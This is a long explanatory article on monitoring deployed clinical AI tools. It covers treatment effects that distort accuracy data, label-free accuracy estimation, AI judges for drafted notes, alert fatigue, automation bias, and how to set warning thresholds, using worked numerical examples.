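Outcome data can mislead even when they are complete, because clinicians act on the model's predictions. Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to develop septic shock. Without treatment, 40 of the 100 would develop it, along with 20 of the other 900. Nurses respond to the alarms, and early antibiotics prevent 25 of the 40 cases.

| | If nobody acts | If the nurses act |
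| --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged patients who develop shock | 40 | 15 |
| Other patients who develop shock | 20 | 20 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 15% |
| Sensitivity | 67% | 43% |

The records now list 25 correct warnings as false. The tool appears less accurate as the ward responds better to its warnings, so growing trust in an unchanged model can look like degradation. *Designing monitoring strategies for deployed machine learning algorithms* (2023) describes this problem for models that predict readmission, where patients with high scores get more follow-up care.

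Clinicians' reactions to alarms can also make a model look better than it is. In Bern, doctors ordered a lactate test within four hours of a BEACON alarm in 74% of cases, compared with 60% in randomly chosen periods. High lactate is one of the signs of circulatory failure, so extra tests may confirm alarms that would otherwise have counted as false. Noori and colleagues caution that the alarms may not have caused the tests, since doctors can independently notice the same decline that the model detects.

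One remedy is to judge the model on patients who did not receive the treatment. Dropping the treated patients doesn't work on its own, because the remaining patients are mostly low-risk. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) shows that monitoring can still be valid if the team checks predictions among comparable patients and one of two assumptions holds.

The stronger assumption is that treatment is unrelated to hidden differences in risk. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with a displayed risk of 40% go untreated only because the ward is busy. If 12 develop shock, the prediction was right. But if nurses skip the patients who look well, perhaps only six develop shock, and the model appears to predict twice the true risk. The weaker assumption allows for this bias if it stays constant. If the untreated group's rate has been 20% every month, a fall to 10% still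 shows that something has changed. The weaker assumption fails if the nurses start to trust the model more, because they then leave a different group untreated. The paper applies its method, a version of CUSUM with limits that adjust over time, to a calculator for nausea after surgery during the pandemic.

Another remedy is to give untreated patients more weight. If 80% of one kind of patient receive treatment, each untreated patient of that kind counts as five. This method requires a record of every factor that affects both treatment and outcome, and some untreated patients of every kind. A hospital could meet both conditions by withholding alarms at random, but it would knowingly leave some patients without a warning.

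### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Several methods try to estimate current accuracy before the true answers are known. The simplest uses the model's confidence. If a tool is 95% sure of its answer on 600 scans and 70% sure on 400, it should be right on 570 + 280 = 850 of the 1,000. This works only if the confidence is still well calibrated. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites evidence that calibration worsens when data change, even where accuracy is partly preserved, and that confidence-based accuracy estimates also become less reliable.

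In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) try to fix the method by correcting the confidence separately for each class of answer, because overconfidence is often worse when some classes are rare. They report better estimates than earlier methods gave on everyday and medical images when the way the images were acquired had changed. However, the correction is learned from old cases, so it relies on the model being overconfident in the same way on new ones.

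Importance weighting estimates a tool's current accuracy from old cases with known answers, giving more weight to those that resemble current patients. Suppose a tool was right for 95% of younger patients and 80% of older ones. If the share of younger patients fell from 70% to 50%, the method would predict a drop in accuracy from 90.5% to 87.5%. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume that P(Y | X), the probability of an outcome given a patient's data, has not changed. If better infection control halves the risk of sepsis at every age, the weights stay the same and so does the estimate. The method also has no cases to reweight for kinds of patients missing from the old data. Other researchers train a second model on simulated changes to predict how performance will fall, but this helps only with the kinds of change they simulated.

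A broken data feed violates the main assumption of importance weighting even when the disease has not changed. On the invented ward, a recorded lactate of 1.2 used to mean a healthy patient. After the laboratory link fails, it can also mean that the patient's true lactate is unknown. Importance weighting would treat these records as an influx of patients with healthy lactates, a group the tool used to judge well, and might estimate that accuracy had gone up. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* aims to handle changes in patients and faults in data together, because most earlier work assumes that the source of the change is known.

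### Judges for generative tools

For a tool that drafts clinical notes, even the correct answer is hard to define, because there are many acceptable ways to write a note. One signal that is easy to measure is how often the model gives the same answer when it is run again on the same input. In logs from a language model that answers questions about sepsis care for quality reports at UC San Diego Health, Noori and colleagues found that repeated runs agreed 95.4% of the time overall, but only 86.4% on whether a note described an infection. A sudden drop in agreement would suggest that something had changed, but high agreement doesn't show that the answers are correct, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time.

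Ideally, clinicians would compare each AI-drafted note with what happened in the visit. But *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) mentions one vendor whose software drafts notes for more than a million visits a week, far too many to review by hand. Developers therefore use an AI judge, a second model that grades the notes against written criteria.

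Judges are poor at noticing omissions, such as a note that leaves out the doctor's advice to seek emergency care if chest pain returns. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a comparison of eight judge designs in which the judges detected added or altered facts well but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from one with a fact removed. In a study of a paediatric tool, judges passed 89% to 100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe.

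The judge can also drift if its supplier updates the underlying model without changing the product's name, or if the hospital revises the criteria. In an audit of three commercial note-writing tools, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A falling score might therefore mean worse notes or a stricter judge, and the score might stay steady while the notes get worse in ways the judge doesn't detect.

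To separate these explanations, the team can have the judge grade the same set of clinician-labelled notes at regular intervals. If those grades change, the judge has changed. But this doesn't test how well the judge grades notes about today's patients, so clinicians also have to review a random sample of new notes without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample must include notes that the judge passed, because they may contain errors it missed.

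Abou Mrad and colleagues propose charting how often clinicians and the judge disagree on these audited notes, using a risk-adjusted CUSUM or a sequential test. Suppose they normally disagree on 4% of notes, and then an update makes the note-writing tool drop follow-up instructions from another 6%. If the judge passes all of those notes, its scores stay flat while disagreement rises to 10%. With 50 audited notes a week and a control limit of 3, a CUSUM designed to detect that rise would signal after about two weeks.

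The team would still have to find out whether the tool, the judge or the mix of patients had changed. Clinicians also disagree with one another. Three urologists who assessed an AI auditor's warnings about 124 consultations reached only slight to fair agreement on which warnings were meaningful. A chart of disagreement therefore needs a baseline from several clinicians grading the same notes, or a change of reviewer could look like drift. The proposal has not yet been tested, and in a review of 49 healthcare studies that used such judges, 13 involved no validation by human experts.

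## What happens when users get too many warnings, or too few?

Once a hospital team knows that a tool has degraded, it has to warn people who may already receive hundreds of other messages a day. Most research on how people respond to such messages concerns clinical alerts and bedside alarms. One important finding, that people tend to ignore a source that is usually wrong, probably applies to degradation alerts too.

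It applies less well in other ways. A nurse who hears a heart alarm can look at the patient and often knows within seconds whether it was false, but she usually can't check a warning that a risk score may be unreliable. She may instead judge that warning by whether she could do anything about it.

Degradation alerts should also be rarer than clinical ones, but only if the software doesn't repeat them for every patient. If the invented ward has 30 patients, each scored every 15 minutes, and every score carries a new warning, staff will receive 480 warnings during a single four-hour failure of the laboratory link.

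### Alarms in intensive care

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day per occupied bed. A nurse caring for two patients would have heard an alarm from one of them about every four minutes.

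Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. Nearly half of all the alarms came from one patient, whose heartbeat gave only a weak signal in six of the seven available ECG views. The monitor missed beats and reported pauses that had not happened, although the seventh view showed the beats clearly enough. Poor input data therefore caused many of the false clinical alerts. Because the 88.8% depends heavily on this one patient, the figure for a typical patient could be quite different.

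Even true alarms often required no action. The researchers confirmed 168 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially deadly heart rhythm, after excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode. Only 12 of these episodes reached 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment.

The alarms most like degradation alerts were the 791,632 technical ones, which indicated problems such as a noisy signal or a loose sensor. About 79% of these were silent text messages about either interference or the failure of a single ECG lead, and they appeared roughly 300 times a day for each occupied bed. Nobody checked how many technical alarms were correct. Many probably were, because activities such as brushing teeth do disturb the ECG, but that disturbance ends when the patient stops. The hospital could turn some of the other alarms into silent messages, but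 the manufacturer had fixed the settings of the technical ones.

Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded. They describe a patient who died in 2010 after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors, of which 30 reported mainly negative effects and 14 reported positive ones. In some cases, hospitals disabled the alarms or avoided using them.

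### Why people stop responding

Researchers use "alert fatigue" for several different processes, which call for different remedies.

| Explanation | Example | Likely remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overload | A doctor opens a record, sees six messages and reads two | Show fewer messages at once |
| Learned distrust | Nine warnings were false, so a nurse ignores the tenth | Make the warnings more accurate |
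| Repetition for the same patient | A doctor dismisses a reminder that she dismissed last month | Repeat it only if something has changed |
| Wearing off | A new message attracts attention in its first week but not in its twentieth | Retire old messages or change how they look |

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested some of these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using the records of 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. Between 2010 and mid-2013 the clinicians received 1.27 million reminders about recommended care and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. The median clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

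For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any one of them. At that rate, a clinician who accepts 20% of reminders when she receives three per visit would accept 14% with four and about 10% with five. The number she accepts per visit would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 and then to 0.49, so adding reminders would reduce the amount of recommended care patients receive. However, the 30% comes from comparing different clinicians, not the same clinician on different days. Clinicians who received more reminders may have had more complicated patients, and the adjustment for patients' illnesses may not have removed that difference.

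Other results fit the overload explanation less well. Clinicians who had more patients or more visits a year were no less likely to accept reminders, although a part-time doctor with few visits can be as rushed as a full-time one. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders. The researchers suspect that an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many drugs they took, explains this.

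Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they could not check more than a million alerts by hand. The study therefore doesn't show whether acceptance fell because of the repetition itself or because users had learned to distrust the reminders.

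Fatigue may not explain all of the effect. After overriding a reminder, clinicians overrode 88% of later ones for the same patient, compared with 52% after accepting the first. A doctor whose patient refused a flu vaccine in October may have the same good reason to dismiss the reminder in November.

The study found little sign that reminders lose their effect over time. Of six new reminders, only the one for flu vaccination in people over 65 got a response that peaked early and then fell, and many of those patients had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders are too few to settle the question, and Ancker and colleagues cite a trial in which doctors' responses to messages about recruiting patients for research fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

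Evidence for learned distrust comes mostly from laboratory work on alarms outside medicine. People tend to respond to an alarm about as often as it is right, a habit known as probability matching. About one in nine of the heart-rhythm alarms in San Francisco was true. A nurse who matched that rate would respond to one alarm in nine, and if true and false alarms sounded alike, she would miss eight of every nine true ones.

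### Prompts during colonoscopy

Some newer studies concern AI that prompts a doctor many times during one procedure. In colonoscopy, the software draws a box on the live video around anything that looks like a polyp. The usual measure of quality is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can become cancerous.

*Computer-Aided Colonoscopy Alert Fatigue and Its Effect on Adenoma Detection* (Huang, Michal and colleagues, 2026) compared early and late procedures among 1,700 colonoscopies in Montreal. *Assessment of the Role of Artificial Intelligence* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) made a similar comparison among 1,780 colonoscopies in Wuhan. MDedge gives the detection rates for the Wuhan study.

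| Share of patients with an adenoma found | Early | Late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Montreal, without AI | 39.4% | 40.9% |
| Montreal, with AI | 49.9% | 39.9% |
| Wuhan, without AI | 13.7% | 5.7% |
| Wuhan, with AI | 23.0% | 22.1% |

In the Montreal study, "late" means a doctor's fourth to seventh procedure of the day. By then the benefit of the AI had disappeared. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite this as evidence that doctors became less responsive to the boxes, but the study compared detection rates, not responses. The benefit may have disappeared for another reason, such as a different mix of patients later in the day.

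In the Wuhan study, by contrast, doctors without AI found fewer adenomas in late sessions, while the detection rate with AI hardly fell, so the prompts may have compensated for ordinary tiredness. The late rate without AI is based on only about 15 patients with an adenoma out of 263. Neither study randomly assigned patients to early or late slots, and together they don't establish that AI prompts become less effective over a day.

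On average, any such fatigue does not seem to cancel the benefit of the AI software. The American Gastroenterological Association's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* describes a cluster-randomised study of more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose by 4 percentage points at the sites that adopted the software and fell slightly at the others.

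### Insulin pumps that returned control to the user

Early automated insulin pumps are a closer parallel to degradation alerts, because they warned about lost or doubtful inputs and then stopped adjusting insulin automatically. The MiniMed 670G, which went on sale in 2017, adjusted insulin according to readings from a glucose sensor. When the sensor data were inadequate, the pump left automatic mode, and the user had to manage the insulin until automatic mode could resume.

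*Review of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems for Type 1 Diabetes* identifies the pump's controller as a proportional-integral-derivative controller, a standard engineering formula also used in cruise control. It calculates a dose from how far glucose is from its target, how far it has been over time, and how fast it is changing. It was not AI in the usual sense of software that learns from data. Some competitors are closer to AI. *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes* describes one, the DBLG1, as partly based on machine learning. But a message that the sensor has failed creates the same work for the wearer whichever method calculates the dose.

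In a before-and-after study of 94 adults using the 670G, time in the target glucose range rose from 69% to 74%, a gain of about 1.2 hours a day. Yet *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults had stopped using it after 12 months, and 30% of children after six. The main reasons included sensor error alerts, excess alarms, and the work of finger-prick tests and calibration, which the sensor needed two to four times a day.

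These reasons are hard to separate, because an inaccurate sensor both triggers alarms and needs more calibration. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* also lists problems with insurance, supplies and wearing the device, so the discontinuation rate does not measure the effect of warnings alone. It cites preliminary studies in which people with higher initial blood sugar used the automatic mode less, although they had more to gain from it.

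Alarms can lead people to stop using a device even when it doesn't control insulin. *Effect of nationwide reimbursement of real-time continuous glucose monitoring* is a two-year study of children who used glucose sensors. Twenty-five stopped using them, and excessive alarms were a reason for seven of those children.

The manufacturer's next system, the 780G, produced fewer alerts. According to *New closed-loop insulin systems*, adolescents and young adults spent more time in the target range with it than with the 670G, and about as much time with low blood sugar. But the 780G also calculated doses differently, so fewer alerts may not explain the improvement. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* reports that with several later systems, the median user spent more than 80% of the time in automatic mode.

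A hospital tool that often withholds its results could lose its users in the same way. With the pumps, exits from automatic mode in the first one to three months may be an early sign that a user is struggling. A hospital could look for a similar sign by counting how often each ward has to use its fallback.

### When users take silence as assurance

Alarm researchers distinguish between compliance (acting when a warning appears) and reliance (carrying on as usual when there is no warning). False warnings mainly reduce compliance, while reliance grows when the system seems to catch every problem.

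Some reliance on the absence of a warning is reasonable. Suppose a data fault affects 1% of scores and a check detects 80% of these faults. If the check raises no warning, the probability of a fault falls from 1% to about 0.2%. But that applies only to faults the check covers. If nobody programmed a check for overdue laboratory results, the feverish woman's nurse can't infer anything about her lactate from the absence of a warning, and the nurse has no way of knowing which checks exist.

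When interference lasts long enough, the San Francisco monitors stop checking for abnormal rhythms, including deadly ones. The patient then sets off no rhythm alarms, just like a patient with a healthy heart. The monitors do sound a continuous foghorn tone when this happens, but they use the same tone for less serious technical problems, such as a blood pressure cuff that fails to deflate.

Software that flags only some data faults can leave patients worse off than software that flags none. Suppose 100 data faults affect a ward in a year, and nurses who stay watchful notice 30% of the faults that the software doesn't flag.

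| Situation | Faults the software flags | Other faults nurses notice | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warnings, watchful nurses | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Good warnings, watchful nurses | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Good warnings, nurses who trust silence | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Poor warnings, nurses who trust silence | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The change from the third row to the fourth could happen without anyone on the ward noticing, for instance if an update disabled some of the checks.

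Relying on AI may also make doctors worse at working without it. According to HealthDay's *Adenoma Detection Rate of Standard Colonoscopy Declines After Exposure to AI-Assisted Colonoscopy*, doctors' adenoma detection rates without AI fell after exposure to AI. Other things may have changed over the same period, so this doesn't prove that the doctors lost skill. If they did lose skill, switching off a degraded tool would leave patients with worse care than they had before the hospital bought it.

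### Wrong advice, and warnings about it

Automation bias can persist even when a tool gives clinicians grounds for doubt. In the trial of biased AI, 457 clinicians assessed written cases rather than real patients. Image-based explanations could have revealed that the AI was relying on the wrong features, but they did not significantly help. Sebin and Karaman Sebin also cite experiments in which clinicians read mammograms (by Dratsch and colleagues) and brain scans for aneurysms as evidence that wrong AI suggestions can sway clinicians.

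They also mention that deliberately withholding some of the AI's recommendations reduced automation bias. A clinician who sees no suggestion has to make her own judgment first. An input-quality check may work the same way if it withholds a doubtful result rather than showing it with a caveat.

An explicit warning can also do harm. Suppose 100 results are labelled "may be unreliable", and clinicians working alone would get 75 of those cases right. If only 60 of the results are right, clinicians who disregard them all get 15 more cases right than if they had followed them. But if the warning is false and 85 of the results are right, disregarding them leads to 10 more errors than following them.

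A fair trial of such labels therefore has to count good results that clinicians reject as well as bad ones that they accept. It also has to measure how clinicians treat unlabelled results, because if some results carry a warning, clinicians may assume that someone has checked all the others and follow them more readily than before.

### Are fewer alerts safer?

The best test of removing false warnings is another study of colonoscopy. *A prospective comparison of two computer aided detection systems* (Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,047 people in Seoul, some examined without AI and the rest with one of two systems. Both systems detected all 80 polyps in test videos, but one produced 3.28 false alarms a minute and the other 1.24.

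| | No AI | More false alarms | Fewer false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with an adenoma found | 44.3% | 43.4% | 50.4% |
| Patients who had only unimportant tissue removed, among those who had any removed | 23.8% | 29.2% | 21.3% |

Only the quieter system improved detection. The noisier one may have distracted doctors or made them distrust it, and it was associated with more unnecessary removals. All eight doctors worked with both systems and without AI, and they didn't know the researchers were interested in false alarms.

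Still, the number of false alarms may not be the whole explanation. The researchers did not randomise patients, and developers had trained the quieter system on 8,756 polyps and the other on 3,121, so the quieter one may have been better at recognising difficult polyps. A system that finds 80 out of 80 in a test could also have a true detection rate of about 96%, so the two systems' detection rates may differ.

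A drop in the number of alerts doesn't show whether staff are getting fewer false warnings or missing real problems. Suppose a hospital's monitoring produces 100 degradation alerts a year, 20 of them true. If an engineer fixes a faulty check that caused 40 of the false alerts, staff get 60 alerts and still hear about all 20 real problems. If the engineer instead switches off the alerts for one unreliable laboratory link, staff may also get 60, but the 40 they no longer see might include 15 of the true ones. The Michigan hospital that switched off its sepsis model in 2020 likewise ended both the false alerts and any correct ones.

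Override rates can mislead too. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists overrode 93% of drug alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant ones and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen even if pharmacists responded to the remaining alerts exactly as before. If they accept 70 of 1,000 alerts, they override 93%. If the hospital then removes 500 alerts that they always override, they accept 70 of the remaining 500 and override 86%.

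A low override rate doesn't prove that alerts are useful either. The New York study counted a reminder as accepted if the clinician clicked "accept" or opened the suggested set of orders, whether or not the patient received the care. Automation bias can also raise acceptance. In the Kenyan clinics, counting every recommendation that reached the final notes as a success would have included 67 harmful ones.

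Users may not complain about alerts even when the alerts don't work. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, one participant said of the record system's ineffective alerts, "we don't rely on those alerts, so there's no fatigue involved there". Others found the lack of useful alerts tiring because they had to search for the information themselves. One wanted a single message saying that all of a patient's blood tests were back.

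A hospital can also reduce one group's alerts by giving the work to another. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a system that sorted alerts before doctors saw them, which reduced the doctors' burden but moved work elsewhere. Counting only the doctors' alerts would overstate how much work the system saved.

Some repeated alerts matter, although repeats seem the safest alerts to remove. After overriding a drug alert, the New York clinicians accepted only 0.1% of later ones for the same patient, so suppressing those would have changed almost nothing. But they accepted 12% of repeated reminders, perhaps because a patient who had refused a test agreed to it at a later visit. On the invented ward, one message to all staff at 02:30 could replace most of the 480 warnings about the broken link. But a nurse who dismissed that message might not connect it with the 8% for the feverish woman, who arrived at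 04:00.

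## Where should the threshold be set?

A hospital can nearly always reduce false warnings by accepting more missed faults. Where it should set the threshold depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose the software estimates a probability p that a patient's data are faulty. If it warns, the warning is false with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × C_miss. Warning is therefore cheaper when

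p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false,

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false warning, the software should warn whenever the probability of a fault exceeds 1/20, or 5%. If the two are equally bad, the threshold should be 50%.

*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether to offer a donated kidney to patients in the usual order or outside it. In their main setting, the researchers treat wrongly leaving the usual order as half as bad as wrongly keeping to it, which gives a threshold of two-thirds. When they varied this ratio from 0.1 to 9, the threshold fell from 91% to 10%.

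The rule works only if p is a true probability, and many scores are not. *Multimodal Deep Learning for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration in the ICU* (2026) describes a model that flags patients with a score above 0.47. If the scores were calibrated, at least 47% of flagged patients would deteriorate, but only 25% did. A Mahalanobis distance or a population stability index isn't a probability. Before applying the rule, the team has to check past cases to see how often each value of the statistic accompanied a real fault.

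### What each mistake costs

C_false includes the time spent checking, any repeat test, and the loss of a good result that clinicians set aside. It should also include a share of the harm caused when people stop responding to later warnings, though that share is harder to estimate.

C_miss is the harm that a warning would have prevented, so it depends on what the recipient can do. *RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for AI-controlled robots, found that changing only the action an alarm triggered could improve the outcome. In the main tests, none of the alarm systems did better than never intervening. Some beat random alarms, but so did a decoy that the researchers deliberately built to be wrong.

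The consequences of missed faults and false warnings also differ between clinical uses. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, compare the harms of wrong predictions for several kinds of tool. An undetected fault in the tool could cause any of these harms. They cite evidence that in septic shock, each hour's delay in effective antibiotics reduces survival by about 7.6% on average. A fault that stops a sepsis alarm from sounding is therefore very dangerous, while a false warning might take up a few minutes of a nurse's time with a paper checklist. When a readmission tool fails, a patient may go home without follow-up visits, but staff often have days to correct the mistake. With a tool that predicts death in intensive care, scores that are too high could lead doctors to discuss ending treatment too early.

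### Five hundred heart tracings a day

In a hypothetical hospital, software checks 500 ECGs a day, 10 of which are unusable. The team can choose between two settings.

| Per day | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 70% |
| Specificity | 95% | 99% |
| Unusable ECGs flagged | 9 | 7 |
| Usable ECGs flagged | 24.5 | 4.9 |
| Total alerts | 33.5 | 11.9 |
| Positive predictive value | 27% | 59% |
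| Unusable ECGs missed | 1 | 3 |

Setting A avoids two misses but produces 19.6 extra false warnings, so it is better only if a miss is more than 9.8 times (19.6/2) as harmful as a false warning.

The cost rule gives the same answer. If A flags everything that B flags, it also flags 21.6 other ECGs, only two of which are unusable. Each extra alert therefore has a 9.3% chance of being right, which equals 1/(1 + 9.8). A manager who looked only at A's positive predictive value of 27% would overestimate how often those extra alerts are right.

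The best setting also depends on how many ECGs are unusable. If a new technician attaches electrodes badly and 50 of the 500 ECGs become unusable, A avoids ten more misses than B and produces only 18 more false warnings. A is then worth using if a miss is more than 1.8 times as bad as a false warning.

All this assumes that staff act on every alert. Suppose instead that they respond to half the alerts under A and 90% under B, and that they can't tell true alerts from false ones. They then catch 4.5 unusable ECGs a day under A and 6.3 under B. They also waste time on about 12 usable ECGs under A and four under B, so B is better however we weigh missed unusable ECGs against false alerts. Staff would catch more under A only if they responded to over 70% of its alerts.

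These response rates are assumptions. For comparison, *Improving alarm performance in the medical intensive care unit using delays* (Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow, 2009) found that clinicians ignored 41% of alerts. But those were bedside alarms, and staff who can recognise a flat tracing at a glance might ignore the false ECG warnings and still act on the true ones. The hospital therefore has to test the threshold and the staff's response together, because choosing a threshold by the detector's accuracy alone can lead to the wrong setting.

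### Forty monitors at once

Suppose a hospital tests 40 of a model's inputs every day, and each test has a 1% chance of a false positive. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false warning on a given day is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%.

Over 30 days, the team should expect 40 × 0.01 × 30 = 12 false warnings.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on census data with 14 inputs and no real change. The population stability index raised a false alarm on all 30 days with 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days with 200 records a day.

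In interviews for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), engineers outside medicine also described silencing alerts after too many false ones. Doing so could hide real drops in performance.

### Waiting for a second day

One remedy is a persistence rule, which sends a warning only if the same input crosses its limit on two consecutive days. If the days are independent, the chance of two false crossings in a row is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Across 40 inputs, that gives 0.12 false warnings a month, or about one every eight months.

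Hospital data are rarely independent from day to day, because many of Monday's inpatients are still there on Tuesday. If a false crossing has a 30% chance of recurring the next day, the team gets 3.6 false warnings a month, 30 times as many as the simple calculation suggests. Tests on a rolling seven-day window have a similar problem, because consecutive windows share six days of data. Dolin and colleagues propose a statistical framework but leave this dependence for future work.

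A persistence rule also delays true warnings. The table compares it with a single test whose stricter limit gives the same 0.12 false warnings a month when days are independent. The calculations assume that each day's statistic follows a bell curve.

| Chance that the fault crosses the usual limit on a given day | Average days to a warning: one crossing | Two crossings in a row | One crossing of the stricter limit |
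| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 12 |
| 80% | 1.3 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Almost 100% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

The persistence rule detects subtle faults sooner than the stricter limit, but it detects obvious ones a day later. If a laboratory link failed on Sunday, operators would not learn of it until Monday night, which is too late.

Google's *Alerting on SLOs*, a guide for engineers who run online services, advises against persistence rules for this reason. In one example, errors must persist for an hour before an alert is sent, so engineers learn of a total outage no sooner than a minor fault. By then, the outage has caused 140% of the errors allowed for the month. Persistence rules can also miss intermittent faults entirely, so a laboratory link that failed every other day would never trigger the two-day rule. A cumulative-sum chart handles such faults better, because one good day lowers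 its score without necessarily resetting it to zero.

At the bedside, persistence rules can remove many alarms with delays of only seconds. In *Multi-parameter vital sign database to assist in alarm optimization*, Welch, Kanter and colleagues (2015) simulated alarms for low blood oxygen using records from 3,430 patients. With the limit at 85%, lengthening the delay from 20 to 40 seconds cut alarms by 44%, from 4.8 to 2.7 per patient per day. In *Reducing Ineffective and False Alarms in the ICU*, Pierson reports that Görges and colleagues calculated that a 19-second delay would eliminate 67% of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no effective action.

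Neither figure shows that the delay is safe. Welch and colleagues, who worked for the company that makes the monitor, did not check whether any of the suppressed alarms mattered. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* calls its estimates of such reductions "hypothetical maximums" and describes the safety of changing the limits as debatable. Some studies also change more than one setting at once. *Retrospective analysis of pulse oximeter alarm settings in an intensive care unit* reports a 62% reduction from combining a lower limit with a longer delay, so it doesn't show how much of the reduction came from the delay.

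### Other ways to cut false warnings

The hospital with 40 monitored inputs has several alternatives to waiting. The figures again assume independent tests.

| Remedy | False warnings a month | Main drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send one message a day listing every crossing | About 10 messages | Little help when false crossings are unrelated |
| Correct for 40 tests by using a 0.025% limit for each | 0.3 | A fault with an 80% chance of detection on its first day now has a 38% chance |
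| Keep 1% for the ten most important inputs and use 0.1% for the rest | 3.9 | Slower to detect faults in the other 30 |
| Alert clinicians at 0.025% and engineers at 1% | 0.3 for clinicians, 12 for engineers | No less work for engineers |

Grouping warnings helps most when one fault affects many inputs. If a laboratory link that carries the results of 12 blood tests fails, one message about the link can replace 12 separate warnings without hiding anything.

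Averaging the inputs before testing them is riskier. *Moving Fast With Broken Data* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that does this at Meta, where models can have tens of thousands of inputs. Engineers there originally received an alert whenever the share of non-missing values for an input fell by more than 30%. They got so many false alerts that they silenced them and eventually abandoned the system. The new method groups correlated inputs into clusters and sends an alert when a cluster's averages look unusual. When the threshold was set to catch 90% of failures, the new method's positive predictive value was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

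The test covered two Instagram systems for about a month each. The gain was 2.9 times in the system with fewer failures and 1.3 times in the other, but the larger figure is imprecise because that system had only about five to ten bad days, depending on the definition of failure. Averaging can also hide a fault in one input. If lactate moves 12 standard deviations from normal and the other 11 blood tests don't move, the group's average moves by only one standard deviation. Meta can often tolerate that, because a model with thousands of inputs may lose little accuracy when one breaks. But on the invented ward, a wrong lactate value was enough by itself to stop the alarm from sounding for the feverish woman.

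Her case also shows a weakness of weighting inputs by importance. Most patients on that ward have no recent lactate result, so the test may contribute little to the model's accuracy on average, yet it raised her predicted risk from 8% to 31%. A team should consider how far an input can move one patient's score as well as its average effect. Shankar and colleagues rejected importance weights for other reasons. One was that the weights change whenever engineers retrain a model, which is less of a problem for a locked medical model.

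The Bonferroni correction in the table divides the permitted false-positive rate by the number of tests. Singh reports that it substantially reduced false alarms, but his detailed results list identical counts with and without it.

Dolin and colleagues instead recommend controlling the false discovery rate, the expected share of warnings that are false. In the simplest version, the program ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth with k × 10%/40. If the tenth smallest is below 2.5%, it flags all ten inputs, whereas a Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level would require each to be below 0.25%. This helps detect a broken link that disturbs many inputs slightly. But when nothing is wrong, every warning is false, so a 10% limit still allows false warnings on up to about three days a month.

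The cost rule implies two thresholds with different recipients, because a false warning does less harm when it interrupts less important work. In the ECG example, the software could prompt an immediate repeat of the 11.9 tracings that B flags and put the other 21.6 that A flags in a queue. A technician who spends a minute on each queued tracing would find two more unusable ECGs in about 22 minutes. This works only if the patients are still in the hospital and the delay does no harm.

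Google's guide applies the same idea to changes over time. It recommends calling an engineer immediately if a service uses 2% of its monthly allowance of errors in one hour, and opening a ticket if it uses 10% in three days. Suppose the invented ward, with 30 patients scored every 15 minutes, accepts stale data in 1% of its 86,400 monthly scores, or 864. Seventeen stale scores in an hour would trigger a call, and 86 in three days would open a ticket. If the feed from the bedside monitors stopped and every new score was stale, the count would reach 17 in about nine minutes. A fault that affected just over one score an hour would open a ticket.

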